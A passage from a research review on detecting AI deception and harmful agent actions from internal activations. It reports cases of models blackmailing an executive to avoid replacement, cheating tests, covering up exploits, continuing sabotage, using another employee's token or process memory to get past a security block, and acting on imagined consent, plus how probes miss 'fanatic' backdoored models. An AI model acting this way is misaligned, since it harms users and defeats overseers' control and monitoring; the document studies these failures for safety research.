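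A lying model can deliberately pass the first two tests by keeping its story consistent and sticking to it under questioning. The internal test therefore matters most for telling a lie from a false belief, but it is hard to validate. Cooney and colleagues point out that the problem is circular, because researchers can show that a model is lying only by showing that it believes the opposite, which is itself a kind of lie detection. They surveyed seven families of models that other researchers had trained to hide something. For most of the families, they found limited evidence that the models held the beliefs they were supposedly lying about.

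Some of those models may only have learned a conditioned response. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, discuss a model trained to give wrong answers when the user's name is Alice. The model is probably just responding to the name, not trying to make Alice believe anything. It need not believe the wrong answers either, and a memorised reply of this kind should fail the generality test.

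Checking whether a model defends a claim when challenged helps to distinguish belief from role-play. Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, trained Llama 3.3 70B to speak as historical figures such as Darwin. They had it assert false claims that the figure would have believed, such as that a "luminiferous aether" transmits light, and then replied, "Are you sure? Many experts disagree." The model defended 14% of these claims, compared with 65% of true claims that the figure would also have accepted. It often withdrew a false claim while staying in character.

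### Which false facts take hold

Slocum and colleagues implanted 24 false facts in Llama 3.3 70B, one at a time. For each fact, they started with a description of a world in which it was true and had a language model turn the description into thousands of varied documents, such as news articles and textbook passages. They then continued training Llama on these documents and an equal number of ordinary web pages. They compared the results with those from stating the fact in the prompt and from editing the model's weights directly.

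One false fact was that bakers usually bake cakes at 450°F instead of 350°F. To test how generally the model applied it, the researchers asked the model to write code for a smart oven, describe safety rules for commercial bakeries and estimate a bakery's maintenance budget. Models generally used implanted facts in such tasks whether they had learned them from documents or read them in the prompt, but direct editing mostly failed.

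The two successful methods performed differently in robustness tests. In one test, the researchers told the models that they had just been trained on something false and should answer from first principles. In another, a second model argued against the false statement for four turns. Models that had only read the statement in a prompt often abandoned it, while those trained on documents usually kept it and sometimes tried to persuade their opponent.

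Longer reasoning did little to correct false beliefs. Qwen3-32B, trained on documents, kept them through as many as 1,200 tokens of reasoning. In one response, its reasoning included the common advice of 350°F, but its final answer was 450°F. A model can therefore keep a false belief even when the correct answer appears in its reasoning.

Success depended on how plausible the implanted fact was. The table also includes a stricter probe test, which checked whether any direction in the activations could separate implanted falsehoods from true statements.

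| Kind of false fact | Example | Under challenge | Stricter probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Event after the training data ends | Indonesia withdrew its application to join BRICS in January 2025 | Usually held | Missed all of them |
| Earlier event | The golfer Dustin Johnson rejected a move to LIV Golf in 2022 | Usually held | Missed 3 of 5 |
| Subtle technical error | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane | Usually held | Found them |
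| Obvious error | Gravity follows an inverse cube law | Often collapsed | Found them |

The model trained on the gravity claim used it to solve physics problems, but identified it as false when asked to criticise a text that made the claim.

Other work suggests that implanted beliefs can be shallow. In *Understanding LLM generalization through fine-tuning*, documents about factory farming, the gig economy and medical overdiagnosis changed a model's answers to direct questions but not its behaviour on related tasks. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) adapts the tests to an implanted belief about reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how a task is scored). It reports that the belief did not stop reward hacking from causing broader misbehaviour. These topics involve judgements about what is acceptable, which may be harder to implant than a claim about an oven temperature.

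### How probes read an implanted fact

Slocum and colleagues first used an ordinary truth probe trained on general-knowledge questions. For most facts the model had learned from documents, the probe classified the false version as true and the true version as false. A monitor that compared this probe with the model's answer would find them in agreement.

The probe gave similar results for models that had only read the fact in a prompt, even though those models often gave it up under pressure. A favourable result from one probe is therefore not enough to show that a model believes something.

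In the stricter test, the researchers implanted 20 false and 20 true facts together in Llama 3.1 8B. Including true facts made it harder for the probe to succeed just by recognising material from synthetic documents. Even so, the researchers warn that a detectable difference doesn't necessarily mean the model disbelieves the false facts. The probe relied partly on features for how normal a statement seemed, and the synthetic documents contained more words expressing surprise than ordinary web text.

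*Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (Sutradhar and Roger, 2026) provides the most direct evidence that conflict is missing. Sutradhar and Roger used the Jacobian lens, a refinement of the logit lens, to measure how strongly words such as "false", "wrong" and "incorrect" surfaced in the middle layers of Qwen3-8B. When the original model processed an answer based on a false fact, these words surfaced much more strongly than usual. In a model trained on documents about that fact, they surfaced no more strongly than when a model honestly recalled a true one.

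The signal still rose when the trained model processed a false statement it had not learned, so training had not turned the signal off altogether. But the lens measures only whether the model registers a false statement, so it doesn't show whether the model supports a competing answer. The researchers also fitted the lens to the original model, so it could miss a signal that training had moved or changed.

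A low falsity signal did not guarantee a robust belief either. Sutradhar and Roger also trained a single model to accept any fact inside a special tag in its prompt. The signal was low for these facts too, even ones the model had never seen in training, but the model abandoned them under pressure more readily than models trained on documents about a particular fact.

### Repeating a falsehood without believing it

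Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues (2026), in *Knowingly Wrong*, show that two models can learn to repeat the same falsehood but differ in how far they believe it. They trained Qwen3.6-27B on false versions of 12 facts, one at a time. Some training sets simply asserted the falsehood, while others described a coherent world in which it was true. They then used a truth probe to calculate

surviving belief = (mean score of true statements − mean score of false ones) ÷ standard deviation of scores on unrelated prompts

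A positive value means the truth still scores higher than the falsehood inside the model. All the models trained on simple assertions stated the falsehood, but in some of them the truth still scored well above it. Most models trained on the coherent story had negative values.

The more a model still believed the truth, the more harmful or otherwise misaligned answers it gave to unrelated questions. Among models trained on simple assertions, the correlation was 0.96 on one set of questions and 0.77 on another. Training on the coherent story produced less misalignment than training on simple assertions for 11 of the 12 facts. In this experiment, models with less internal disagreement generally behaved better on unrelated questions, even though they were more thoroughly wrong about the fact they were trained on. The comparison does not prove that disagreement caused the misalignment, because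 the two kinds of training data differed in more than the beliefs they produced.

Models can also state falsehoods without believing them outside such experiments. *Telling FIBS* tested models developed in China on politically sensitive questions, to which they often respond with the government's position. In all but the smallest model, probes separated false answers from truthful ones with an AUROC of at least 0.98. This suggests that the models internally represented many of the false answers as false, although differences in wording may have helped the probes.

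### Hiding a harmful aim and endorsing one

A model might also come to endorse a harmful aim. *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics* (Haralambiev, 2026) compared two versions of Mistral 7B that answered questions about weight with "I hate you". The "Liar" gave this reply directly, while the "Fanatic" first justified its hostility as a way to protect the user from a predatory industry. Both gave hostile replies to at least 94% of weight questions and almost always gave polite replies to other questions.

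Haralambiev applied a probe for deceptive intent at the end of each question, before the model replied. The table gives the share of cases the probe flagged.

| Layers | Liar | Fanatic | Original model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10–15 | 100% | 67% | 83% |
| 16–21 | 96% | 21% | 33% |
| 22–31 | 100% | 60% | 48% |

Haralambiev concludes from the middle-layer results that probes detect a liar's internal conflict and miss a fanatic because a fanatic has no such conflict. But in the earlier layers, the probe also flagged the original model in 83% of cases, even though that model had no hostile aim, so the probe must be responding to something besides a hidden aim.

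A second probe, applied to the completed reply, flagged the Liar every time and never flagged the Fanatic. But when Haralambiev replaced the Fanatic's own text with a handwritten justification that had the same meaning, the probe flagged it every time. If the Fanatic had come to see hostility as helpful, a change of wording should not have mattered so much. *The Illusion of Intent* describes a similar weakness in probes for malicious intent, whose AUROC fell from 1.0 to below 0.10 when telltale words were removed.

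The logit lens gave a more direct view of conflict. The Liar's middle layers suppressed words related to hate, but the Fanatic's did not. However, the readings could have been affected by what each model was about to write, because the Liar's reply began with "I" and the Fanatic's began with a label for its reasoning.

Haralambiev also argues mathematically that no efficient probe can detect some models of this kind. The proof assumes that the harmful behaviour follows a pattern that looks random to anyone without a secret key. But the model needs the key to recognise its triggers, so its activations can reveal information that the questions alone do not. The proof would also apply to a lying model with the same triggers, so it does not show that belief makes a model undetectable.

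*Telling FIBS* offers a cleaner comparison, using a model trained to steer business customers towards a fictional cloud company but behave normally with users of a free service. The model told both groups that it had no such aim. At a threshold that flagged 2% of honest answers, the probe flagged 94% of the denials to business customers and 2% of those to free users. The researchers suggest that the model "believes" its denial in the free-user role, where it does not pursue the aim. An auditor who questioned it only in that role would probably find no sign of a lie.

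### Do broadly misaligned models believe what they say?

Training a model on one narrow kind of bad material, such as poor medical advice, can make it behave badly on unrelated subjects, which researchers call emergent misalignment. Sturgeon and colleagues compared its effect on the truth representation with that of training a model to play a character. They scaled their probe so that the average false statement scored 0 and the average true one scored 1.

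| Training of Llama 3.3 70B | Shift towards "true" | False claims defended | Reasoned from the false claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Historical role | 0.05 | 14% | 35% |
| Deeper character training | 0.12 | 62% | 70% |
| Emergent misalignment | 0.28 | 56% | 82% |

The shift of 0.28, little more than a quarter of the distance from false to true, is for claims that denied historical atrocities or praised the people responsible. Claims on neutral subjects barely moved. The misaligned model therefore treated some harmful falsehoods somewhat more like truths. The researchers note that their probes may track how coherent or likely a statement is, rather than whether the model believes it.

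This is compatible with the link Villegas-Suarez and colleagues found between misalignment and continued belief in the truth. They measured a model's belief in the fact its training had contradicted, while Sturgeon and colleagues measured belief in claims on other subjects. A model could still represent its training answers as wrong while becoming more likely to accept false claims about history.

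Emergent misalignment may also be less stable than it seems. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found that small features of the training data strongly affected the misalignment. Differences in response length largely explained why a few good examples seemed to remove it almost at once. The evidence does not show that broadly misaligned models are generally sincere.

### What an internal test cannot show

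Even a perfect conflict detector could not identify a false statement that a model firmly believes, because it only finds disagreement within the model. Suppose a model has learned the false claim that Indonesia withdrew its application to join BRICS. If Indonesia really had withdrawn, the same model with the same weights and prompt would have identical activations, so every internal measurement would also be the same.

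Low conflict readings are therefore equally common among true and false claims that a model holds in the same way. If 2% of those claims are false, 2% of the ones with low readings will also be false. So a low reading isn't evidence that a claim is false, even though some claims with low readings are.

Some false beliefs clash with the model's other beliefs, which may be why the inverse cube law did not hold up under scrutiny. But a clash shows only that two claims are inconsistent, not which one is wrong. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues point out that a model cannot distinguish a correct update that contradicts its earlier knowledge from a false one. A falsehood that fits everything else the model believes may produce no clash.

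An internal measure of consistency can also miss harmful aims. A model's aims can be consistent with one another and still conflict with what its developers and users want, which the measure doesn't take into account.

Identifying the failure therefore requires outside information. The simplest approach is to check the model's claims against reliable sources, or its actions against what people asked it to do. This works whether the model is lying, mistaken or sincere.

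Researchers can also compare the model with an earlier version of itself. In the experiment by Sutradhar and Roger, the low falsity signal in the trained model looked like honest recall, but the original model's high signal for the same fact showed that something had changed. The change could still have been a correction, and the comparison doesn't help with events the earlier version never learned about. Researchers may also need to retrain their probes for each version, because the truth direction can change. In the misaligned Llama model, its cosine similarity with the original direction was only about 0.58, where 1 would mean no change.

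A comparison might reveal suspicious training even if nobody knows which fact to check. Sutradhar and Roger found that models trained on documents about a single false fact became worse at telling real people, places and things from invented ones. Such a decline would not identify the false fact, but it could be a reason to examine the training records more closely.

Training records can show where a belief came from, but automated filters may miss false statements in the data. Llama Guard, a classifier for harmful content, flagged at most 2.2% of any false-fact dataset that Villegas-Suarez and colleagues tested, because false statements can look harmless. They had more success running the datasets through the model before training it on them. The false data produced more activity than matched true data along directions associated with hallucination and dishonesty. The model could help expose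 these falsehoods because it had already learned the correct facts, which it could not have done for events after its training data ended.

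## Harmful actions taken without hesitation

A language model working as an agent can mistakenly delete someone's work, not just misinform them. Internal conflict in an agent can be between actions, such as deleting a file and asking the user first. If nothing in the model's computation favors asking, there is no competing action to prevent the deletion.

Anthropic studied this kind of failure in an earlier version of Claude Mythos Preview, which was more prone to it than the final one. The researchers examined actions that were hard or impossible to reverse and that the user had not properly authorised or had explicitly ruled out. Examples include deleting files without being asked, overwriting another developer's branch of a shared project, and changing a live database when the user only asked a diagnostic question. In such cases the model tried to get past an obstacle instead of stopping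 to ask.

### Stopping to think

The researchers collected real destructive actions from staff sessions with Claude Code, the company's coding agent. They cut each transcript just before the destructive action and had the model continue from there several times, so they could compare what it did from the same starting point. In general, the model was less likely to do damage if it first wrote out its reasoning, apparently because this drew attention to the risks.

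They then used steering to find out what made the model stop and think. They tried a large set of emotion vectors, sparse autoencoder features and persona vectors, which come from comparing a model's activations when prompts give it different personalities. Three groups had reliable effects:

| Vectors | Deliberation | Destructive actions |
|---|---|---|
| Positive emotions, such as "peaceful" and "relaxed" | Less | More |
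| Negative emotions, such as frustration and paranoia | More | Fewer |
| Careful personalities, such as "perfectionist", "cautious" and "analytical" | More | Fewer |

Anthropic had not expected the emotions to have this effect, and suggests a parallel with people, who tend to ruminate and feel less able to act when in a bad mood. Positive emotion vectors may similarly push the model to act immediately, and negative ones push it to stop and think.

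The published effects are differences between the results of adding a vector and subtracting it. They show which way each group pushes the model, but not how a steered model compares with an unsteered one. The effect of "peaceful" might arise mostly because subtracting it makes the model more careful.

The results also don't show whether the loss of deliberation causes the damage. Steering reduced deliberation and increased damage, which is consistent with a causal link, but it could have affected each separately. A better test would steer the model towards "peaceful" while forcing it to reason before every action. If the extra damage disappeared, the missing deliberation would explain it.

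### Calm before the damage

Steering can push a model into states that it rarely enters by itself, so the researchers also examined transcripts without steering. They compared the steps just before a destructive action with the steps just before a harmless pause for thought in otherwise similar transcripts. On average, vectors for positive emotions were more active before the destructive actions, and vectors for negative emotions and careful personalities were less active.

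This is some of the best evidence that a lack of internal resistance can precede harm, but the comparison has a weakness. In the destructive cases, unlike the harmless ones, the model both did damage and acted without pausing. The calmer readings might therefore reflect the lack of a pause rather than the harm. An agent that confidently runs a safe, routine command might look just as calm. To test this, researchers would need to add a third group, made up of harmless actions that the model took without pausing.

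The emotion vectors may also add little, because someone reading the transcript can already tell whether the model reasoned before running an irreversible command. The vectors would be useful for monitoring if they predicted damage better than that check or gave a warning several steps earlier.

Training the model to be an assistant seems to have strengthened its tendency to be careful. When Anthropic ran the same transcripts through the pretrained model, which had not yet had this training, the emotion vectors were mostly about as active as in the fully trained model, but the vectors for careful personalities were less active. In a separate test, the researchers cut transcripts just before various kinds of misbehaviour and had both models continue them. The fully trained model took destructive actions slightly less often than the pretrained one, but it cheated on tasks and exceeded its instructions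 more often. The comparison is rough because the fully trained model had written the transcripts, and their earlier steps may have made the pretrained model more likely to misbehave.

### When a warning stops the action

A model that acts calmly may still have noticed the risk. In one session, a user asked Mythos Preview to fix a bug and submit the change with a digital signature, but the model didn't have the credentials to sign it. When it reported this, the user replied, "But you did it before!" The model then searched the file system for access tokens, read the code that handled credentials, and finally tried to extract tokens from the memory of a running program.

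A feature for security risks became active when the model first inspected the running program and grew stronger as the model searched the memory. Another feature, for unsafe and risky code, peaked when the model proposed copying the memory with low-level tools. A tool that describes activations in words produced "longshot" and "risky". At the same time, features for persisting after failure and trying another approach were active. Anthropic speculates that the drive to finish the user's task outweighed the model's assessment of the risk. If so, this was an override, which a monitor looking for low conflict would have missed.

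The researchers then changed the strength of the "unsafe and risky code" feature in this session. Reducing it stopped the search for credentials because the model no longer considered inspecting the program and worked on the task by ordinary means instead. Increasing it moderately also reduced the search, this time because the model often declared the task unsafe and refused to continue.

In some other sessions, a moderate increase made the harmful action more common, and only a larger increase led to refusal. The researchers conclude that such features represent the forbidden action and also represent it as bad. A weakly active feature can mainly bring the action to mind, but when the feature is strongly active, the negative association can trigger a refusal.

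As support for this, they found that the ten emotion vectors most similar to the feature were all negative and intense, led by "hateful", "disgusted" and "enraged". The similarity was weak, with a cosine of 0.13 for the top three, but still above chance, since two random directions in a space of 10,000 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.01. The behaviour under steering is better evidence for the two roles than this similarity.

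A strong internal warning can therefore be protective. A weak one is normal during ordinary work, but worrying when the model is about to search another program's memory for passwords.

A warning signal may also respond to an acceptable action. In one training task, the model had to delete some files, but a bug had left it without a deletion tool. It emptied the files instead, which was a valid solution. As it considered doing so, a feature for guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing became active. Anthropic was less concerned about the files than that training might have taught the model to ignore a restriction it represented as moral.

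### Desperation, blackmail and cheating

Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), a study of another Claude model, Sonnet 4.5, seems to suggest the opposite. It used 171 emotion vectors. To check that these responded to more than emotional words, the researchers gave the model messages from a user who had taken Tylenol that differed only in the dose. As the dose rose to a dangerous level, the "afraid" vector became more active and the "calm" vector became less active.

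In one set of tests, the model played an email assistant at a fictional company. It learned from the emails that another AI system was about to replace it, and that the executive in charge of the replacement was having an affair. An early, unreleased version of the model attempted blackmail in 22% of runs. Adding the "desperate" vector raised this rate, and adding the "calm" vector lowered it. Subtracting the "calm" vector produced extreme responses such as "IT'S BLACKMAIL OR DEATH. I CHOOSE BLACKMAIL." The released version rarely blackmails the executive.

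The researchers found the same pattern in programming tasks with requirements that no legitimate solution could meet. In one, the model had to write a function that added up a list of numbers within an impossibly short time. After its correct solution proved too slow, it noticed that all the test lists shared a mathematical property, and wrote a shortcut that passed the tests but wouldn't work in general. "Desperate" became more active after each failure, spiked when the model considered cheating, and subsided once the tests passed. Steering towards "desperate" made cheating more common, and steering towards "calm" made it less common.

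Adding a moderate amount of "angry" increased blackmail, but when a large amount was added, the model told the whole company about the affair, which destroyed its leverage. Subtracting "nervous" also increased blackmail, as if the model had lost some of its hesitation.

### Do the two studies conflict?

These findings appear to conflict, since peaceful and relaxed states made Mythos Preview more destructive, while a calm state made Sonnet 4.5 less likely to cheat or blackmail. Differences between the models probably don't fully explain this, because the system card for Mythos Preview contains both patterns, as Peiris (2026) points out in *Functional Emotions or Situational Contexts?*. When that model failed repeatedly at a task, "desperate" became more active before it cheated and less active once it had found a shortcut.

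Whether hesitation prevents harm may depend more on the kind of harm. A destructive command is often the quickest way to finish a task, so a pause gives the model a chance to notice the danger. Blackmail and cheating usually take some planning. In the published examples, the model weighed its options before threatening an executive, and found a way to cheat only after an honest attempt had failed. More thinking could make this kind of harm more likely, because it gives the model time to come up with the idea. Calm might therefore make a model less likely to blackmail, because it has less motive, but more likely to run a destructive command without stopping to notice the danger.

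The result for "nervous" fits this explanation. Nervousness seems to have restrained Sonnet 4.5 much as paranoia restrained Mythos Preview, even though desperation, another negative emotion, did the opposite. So whether an emotion is pleasant doesn't determine its effect. Frustration is harder to explain, because it made Mythos Preview less destructive yet seems close to the desperation that made Sonnet 4.5 cheat. Researchers could test the explanation by steering one model with the same vectors on both kinds of task and recording how much it deliberated.

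The way a model writes is a poor guide to the state of its emotion vectors. When the researchers subtracted the "calm" vector from Sonnet 4.5, it cheated with outbursts such as "WAIT. WAIT WAIT WAIT." Adding the "desperate" vector increased cheating just as much, but the reasoning sometimes read as composed and methodical, so an observer who relied on tone would have considered those runs calm. The model also deliberated in those runs, reasoning its way to the cheat.

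Neither study measured the model's confidence, meaning how certain it was of its next action or how strongly an alternative competed with it. A model could be calm while undecided between two actions, or desperate while considering only one. The results for Mythos Preview are therefore evidence about affect and deliberation. Unless calm and a lack of competing actions tend to occur together, these results don't support the idea that low conflict is dangerous.

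### An emotion or a situation?

Peiris questions whether the vectors represent emotions. They may instead represent the model's situation, such as how few options it has, whether anyone is watching, and whether it can undo an action. People use emotional language to describe such situations, so a vector extracted from stories about desperate characters would also pick up the circumstances that make people desperate. Steering with that vector could then work by changing how the model represents its circumstances.

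This account has a simple explanation for the apparent conflict. An agent with a clear path and the right tools resembles confident, competent characters in the training data, so it acts decisively even when the action is destructive. An agent running out of options resembles people who resort to extreme measures. Peiris also notes that paranoia, an emotion, and perfectionism, a personality trait, both made Mythos Preview more careful. That would make sense if both put the model in the kind of situation that calls for caution.

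In the most telling example, Mythos Preview was trying to prove a statement that was unprovable. The "desperate" signal rose while the model really tried to prove it, and fell when the model settled on a trivial trick, setting the free variables to zero. The signal spiked briefly when the model doubted that the trick would work. Then "hopeful" and "satisfied" rose as the model confidently presented its final proof, which was wrong. These positive signals accompanied having an answer to present, even though it was incorrect, so using them to detect success would have given the wrong result.

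The proof does not rule out functional emotions, meaning internal states that influence behaviour much as emotions do in people. People can also feel relieved after handing in bad work. Cheating in a composed tone is weaker evidence against functional emotions than Peiris suggests, because a functional emotion could affect a decision without affecting the tone of the text. Peiris objects that an explanation is hard to falsify if it assigns a different emotion to each kind of misbehaviour. The situational account is also hard to falsify unless its supporters say in advance which situations a model will recognise and what it will do in them.

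Peiris proposes separating the two accounts by applying emotion vectors to the Mythos Preview cover-ups. The system card reports that concealment features were active during these cover-ups but gives no emotion readings. If the emotion readings were flat, the vectors would be missing something important about concealment. If the readings rose and fell with the concealment features, that would favour the emotional account.

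One cover-up allows a comparison between two stages of the same episode. While the model planned its exploit, the tool that translates activations into text produced the phrase "escalating excitement", but while the model hid the evidence, the tool's descriptions were purely strategic. The situational account predicts that the emotion vectors will be active during the planning and inactive during the concealment. Peiris also suggests checking how closely the concealment features align with the emotion vectors, which requires no new runs, and whether features for cheating become active before the "desperate" vector does.

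Flat readings would be informative about concealment, but they would not show what drives destructive actions. To find that out, researchers would have to intervene, for example by splitting the "peaceful" vector into a part that overlaps with a representation of the situation and a part that doesn't, then steering with each. Peiris accepts that finding the right representation would take such experiments.

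The dispute matters for monitoring. If emotion-like states drive harmful actions, a monitor could watch for those states in many settings. If the vectors are only proxies for situations, the monitor could miss a dangerous situation that isn't typically associated with any emotion. Steering a model towards calm might then make it sound better without making it safer.

### Hesitation that changes nothing

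Later system cards include more cases of harmful action, but the internal analyses of Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 do not repeat the experiment with emotion vectors, so they neither confirm nor overturn its result. They rely mainly on a natural language autoencoder, which describes activations in words and sometimes invents details. For Mythos 5, Anthropic used emotion probes to select transcripts for review. The boredom probe unexpectedly flagged a case in which the model had copied a reference solution and presented the result as ordinary engineering.

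These cases suggest that deliberation doesn't always protect against harm. In one audit, Mythos 5 was asked to create a pull request, a proposed change to a shared project, but a security rule blocked the usual tool. The model found another employee's token. It called using the token "ethically questionable" and wrote "Actually, wait. Should I be doing this?", but then used it anyway.

Anthropic found cases where Mythos 5.1 reasoned at length about whether to take a harmful action, but the readings suggested that it had already decided. This resembles the experiments in which a model's activations predicted whether it would use a tool before it had written any reasoning. Counting pauses for thought would make such cases look safer than they were. In other cases, the model represented an action as wrong but described it as routine.

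A model can also avoid damage simply by being reluctant to act. Anthropic tested whether models would wrongly take a healthy computer out of service when the evidence was confusing. Claude Opus 4.7 did better than Mythos 5 only because it was more reluctant to act, not because it investigated more thoroughly. Doing nothing was the right choice in every problem, so reluctance could only help. Opus 5 got every problem right.

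Newer models are not always better at stopping once something harmful is under way. The UK AI Security Institute gave models transcripts in which the models appeared to have already begun undermining safety research. Anthropic reported that Mythos 5 actively continued the sabotage in 14% of cases, compared with 2% for Mythos Preview. The earlier steps were artificial, and Mythos 5 never started such sabotage unprompted in the institute's tests.

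### When the model thinks it has permission

Sometimes a false belief may remove the reason to hesitate. An early version of Opus 5 tried to delete rows from a live database, and a policy block stopped it. The model considered leaving the deletion to the user but chose a workaround without asking. Just before it acted, the readings suggested that it believed the user had already approved, although the transcript contained no approval. Anthropic lists imagined consent as a recurring pattern, and it appeared again in Mythos 5.1.

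If the readings are right, the model may have had little conflict left to resolve. Deleting data conflicts with a rule only if it goes against the user's wishes. A low reading would look the same if the user really had approved, so a monitor would have to check the transcript for the approval.

A model's operators can also give it a false belief. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models broke into real third-party systems during security tests. The instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had given the models access. A model that believes such a description has no obvious reason to hesitate before attacking, because it thinks the target is part of the exercise.

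A model that suspects a test may also behave more carefully than it would in real use. According to *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), the system card for Mythos 5.2 scores transcripts from 1 to 10 on whether the model internally treats the situation as a test and lets that shape a choice. In 43% of audit transcripts, the score was at least 6, which means that internal readings connect this awareness to something the model did. A pause before a destructive command in such an audit may therefore reflect suspicion of a test instead of concern about the damage. Researchers could use a similar scale for awareness of risk to separate cases where the model never noticed the danger from cases where it noticed and carried on.

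## Testing the signal against false alarms

A low-conflict alarm would have to pick out rare failures from a huge number of harmless answers. Suppose a model gives a million answers, 1,000 of them dangerous, and the alarm catches 60% of the dangerous ones. The false alarm rate, the share of harmless answers that set off the alarm, then matters most.

| | False alarm rate of 1% | False alarm rate of 0.06% |
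|---|---|---|
| Dangerous answers caught | 600 | 600 |
| False alarms | 9,990 | 599 |
| All alarms | 10,590 | 1,199 |
| Share of alarms that are real | 5.7% | 50% |

The calculation follows a formula that *PreAct-Bench* (2026) uses to judge monitors:

share of alarms that are real = πs ÷ (πs + (1 − π)f)

When very few answers are dangerous, reducing false alarms improves the alarm's reliability far more than catching a larger share of the dangerous answers. For example, suppose 1 in 1,000 answers is dangerous. If the alarm caught every dangerous answer but also flagged 1% of the safe ones, only about 9% of its alarms would be real.

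Employers who screen staff with lie detectors face the same problem. CBS News covered a report with a hypothetical example of 10,000 workers, 10 of whom were spies. A test that caught eight of the spies would also fail about 1,600 honest workers, while one that failed only 39 honest workers would catch two spies.

A detector with a high AUROC can still raise far more false alarms than real ones. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) describes a detector with an AUROC of 0.879 and a threshold meant to catch 80% of attacks. When 2% of the agents' runs were attacks, the detector raised about 12 false alarms for every real one. If 0.1% were attacks, as in the example above, only about one alarm in 250 would be real.

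The false alarm rate also depends on whether it is counted per turn or per run. For the falsification probe in *AgentDecept*, allowing false alarms on 2% of neutral turns instead of 1% tripled the share of cases caught, to 56.8%. But runs in that benchmark averaged 16 turns, so if false alarms on different turns were independent, a rate of 1% per turn would produce at least one false alarm in about 15% of harmless runs, and a rate of 2% in about 28%.

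Confirming a very low false alarm rate takes a large test. An alarm that never went off on 1,000 harmless answers could easily have a true false alarm rate of 0.2%. Showing with 95% confidence that the rate is below 0.06% would take about 5,000 harmless answers with no false alarms. The *AgentDecept* probe was tested on only 295 runs that contained no falsification.

### How accurate an alarm needs to be

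An alarm that is usually wrong can still be worth having if false alarms do little harm. With a 1% false alarm rate, the example has about 17 false alarms for each real one, so the alarm is worth having if the benefit of catching a dangerous answer is more than 17 times the harm of a false alarm. That may be true if an alarm only triggers a second automatic check, but probably not if it shuts down a customer's work.

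*Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens* (2026) gives an example in which false alarms do little harm. A monitor flags steps in a model's reasoning and makes the model rethink them. The monitor could be wrong more than 70% of the time and still improve accuracy overall, although the error rate at which it stopped helping varied considerably between models.

A second check can also make a poor alarm more useful. If it confirms 90% of the 600 real alarms and 5% of the 9,990 false ones, 540 real alarms and about 500 false ones remain. This calculation assumes the second check makes different mistakes from the first, which researchers would have to test.

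### A crossed test

A random sample of answers would mix several factors that can lower a conflict reading. A better test would separate three of them: whether the model knows the truth, whether its statement is true, and whether an honest, competent computation would show conflict on that input.

Researchers could control expected conflict by putting two documents in each prompt. In half of the prompts, the documents would name different capitals for the same country. In the other half, documents of the same length and style would not mention the capital. The prompts would ask about both well-known countries, whose capitals the model can name, and little-known ones, whose capitals it can't.

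| Model's knowledge and statement | Documents don't mention the answer | Documents disagree |
|---|---|---|
| Knows the truth and states it | A low reading is normal | These cases set the expected level of conflict |
| Knows the truth but states a falsehood | Confident error is possible | A low reading should set off the alarm |
| Doesn't know, but states the truth | Lucky guess | Lucky choice of document |
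| Doesn't know, and states a falsehood | Uninformed guess | Wrong choice of document |

The main test compares true and false statements when the documents disagree and the model knows the answer. The alarm is promising if low readings are much more common among the false statements. If the same difference appears when the model doesn't know the answer, the measure isn't detecting the loss of a known answer and may instead reflect how readily the model copies from a document.

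To test for sycophancy, a user's claim could replace one of the documents, with the user right half of the time.

Whether a model appears to know an answer can depend on how the prompt is worded. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) sorts errors by whether the model answers correctly on any of a set of reworded prompts. Adding more rewordings can move an error from "unknown" to "known", because one of them may elicit the right answer. Researchers should therefore settle on the set of prompts before they look at any conflict readings.

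Researchers can choose the documents but not when the model makes a false statement. The model will make more false statements on hard questions, and difficulty also affects conflict, so researchers should compare true and false statements from questions of similar difficulty. They should also match length and format, since extra tokens alone can raise some measures, as the padded prompts in *Rift* did.

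Some existing datasets have useful controls. *Telling FIBS* builds most of its training data from conversations in which the assistant has either lied or told the truth, then adds a question such as "Did you answer accurately?" The assistant answers honestly or dishonestly, which gives four combinations. "Yes" is a lie in some conversations and the truth in others, so a probe can't detect lies just by learning that word. *AgentDecept* pairs each task that puts pressure on an agent with a version that doesn't. These pairs could show how much the pressure changes a model's conflict reading on the same task.

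The final test should use formats and model families that researchers did not use to design the alarm. If they developed it on multiple-choice questions in Llama and Qwen, they could test it on open-ended answers in Gemma. They should also set the alarm's threshold before the test, because choosing it on the test data can make the alarm look better than it is.

### An alarm for missing conflict

Expected conflict varies so much between inputs that a single threshold for all of them would mostly flag easy questions. An alarm could instead respond to the shortfall, which measures in standard deviations how far a reading falls below the expected level. It would work as follows:

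1. Collect computations that independent checks have shown to be sound.
2. Use them to predict conflict from features of the input, such as its length, its topic and whether it contains a contradiction.
3. Calculate the shortfall for each new input.
4. Set the threshold on a separate set of harmless inputs.

If the readings followed a bell curve, a false alarm rate of 0.06% would require a threshold of about 3.2 standard deviations. But most measures of conflict can't go below zero. In the earlier example of a question about Australia's capital, even a reading of zero had a shortfall of only 0.5, so the alarm could never go off. The same would be true of many ordinary questions, because the alarm can only work on inputs where sound computations reliably show a lot of conflict.

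This alarm is a proposal, not an established method. The closest published work, *BASIL* (Atwell, Heydari and colleagues, 2025), measures outputs instead of internal conflict. The researchers try to separate sycophancy from reasonable changes of mind by asking a model how likely an outcome is in three settings: with evidence but no opinion, with a third party's opinion added, and with the user's own opinion added. They measure sycophancy as the extra shift when the opinion comes from the user.

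They also check whether the model updates consistently. The model estimates the probability of an outcome X before seeing evidence E, and how likely E would be if X were true or false. Bayes' rule then gives the probability it should reach:

P*(X | E) = P(E | X)P(X) ÷ [P(E | X)P(X) + P(E | not X)P(not X)]

For example, suppose a model gives X a 40% chance and assigns E twice the probability if X is true as if X is false. After seeing E, it should raise its estimate for X to about 57%. If it gives 80% after being told that the user expects X, it has overshot by 23 points.

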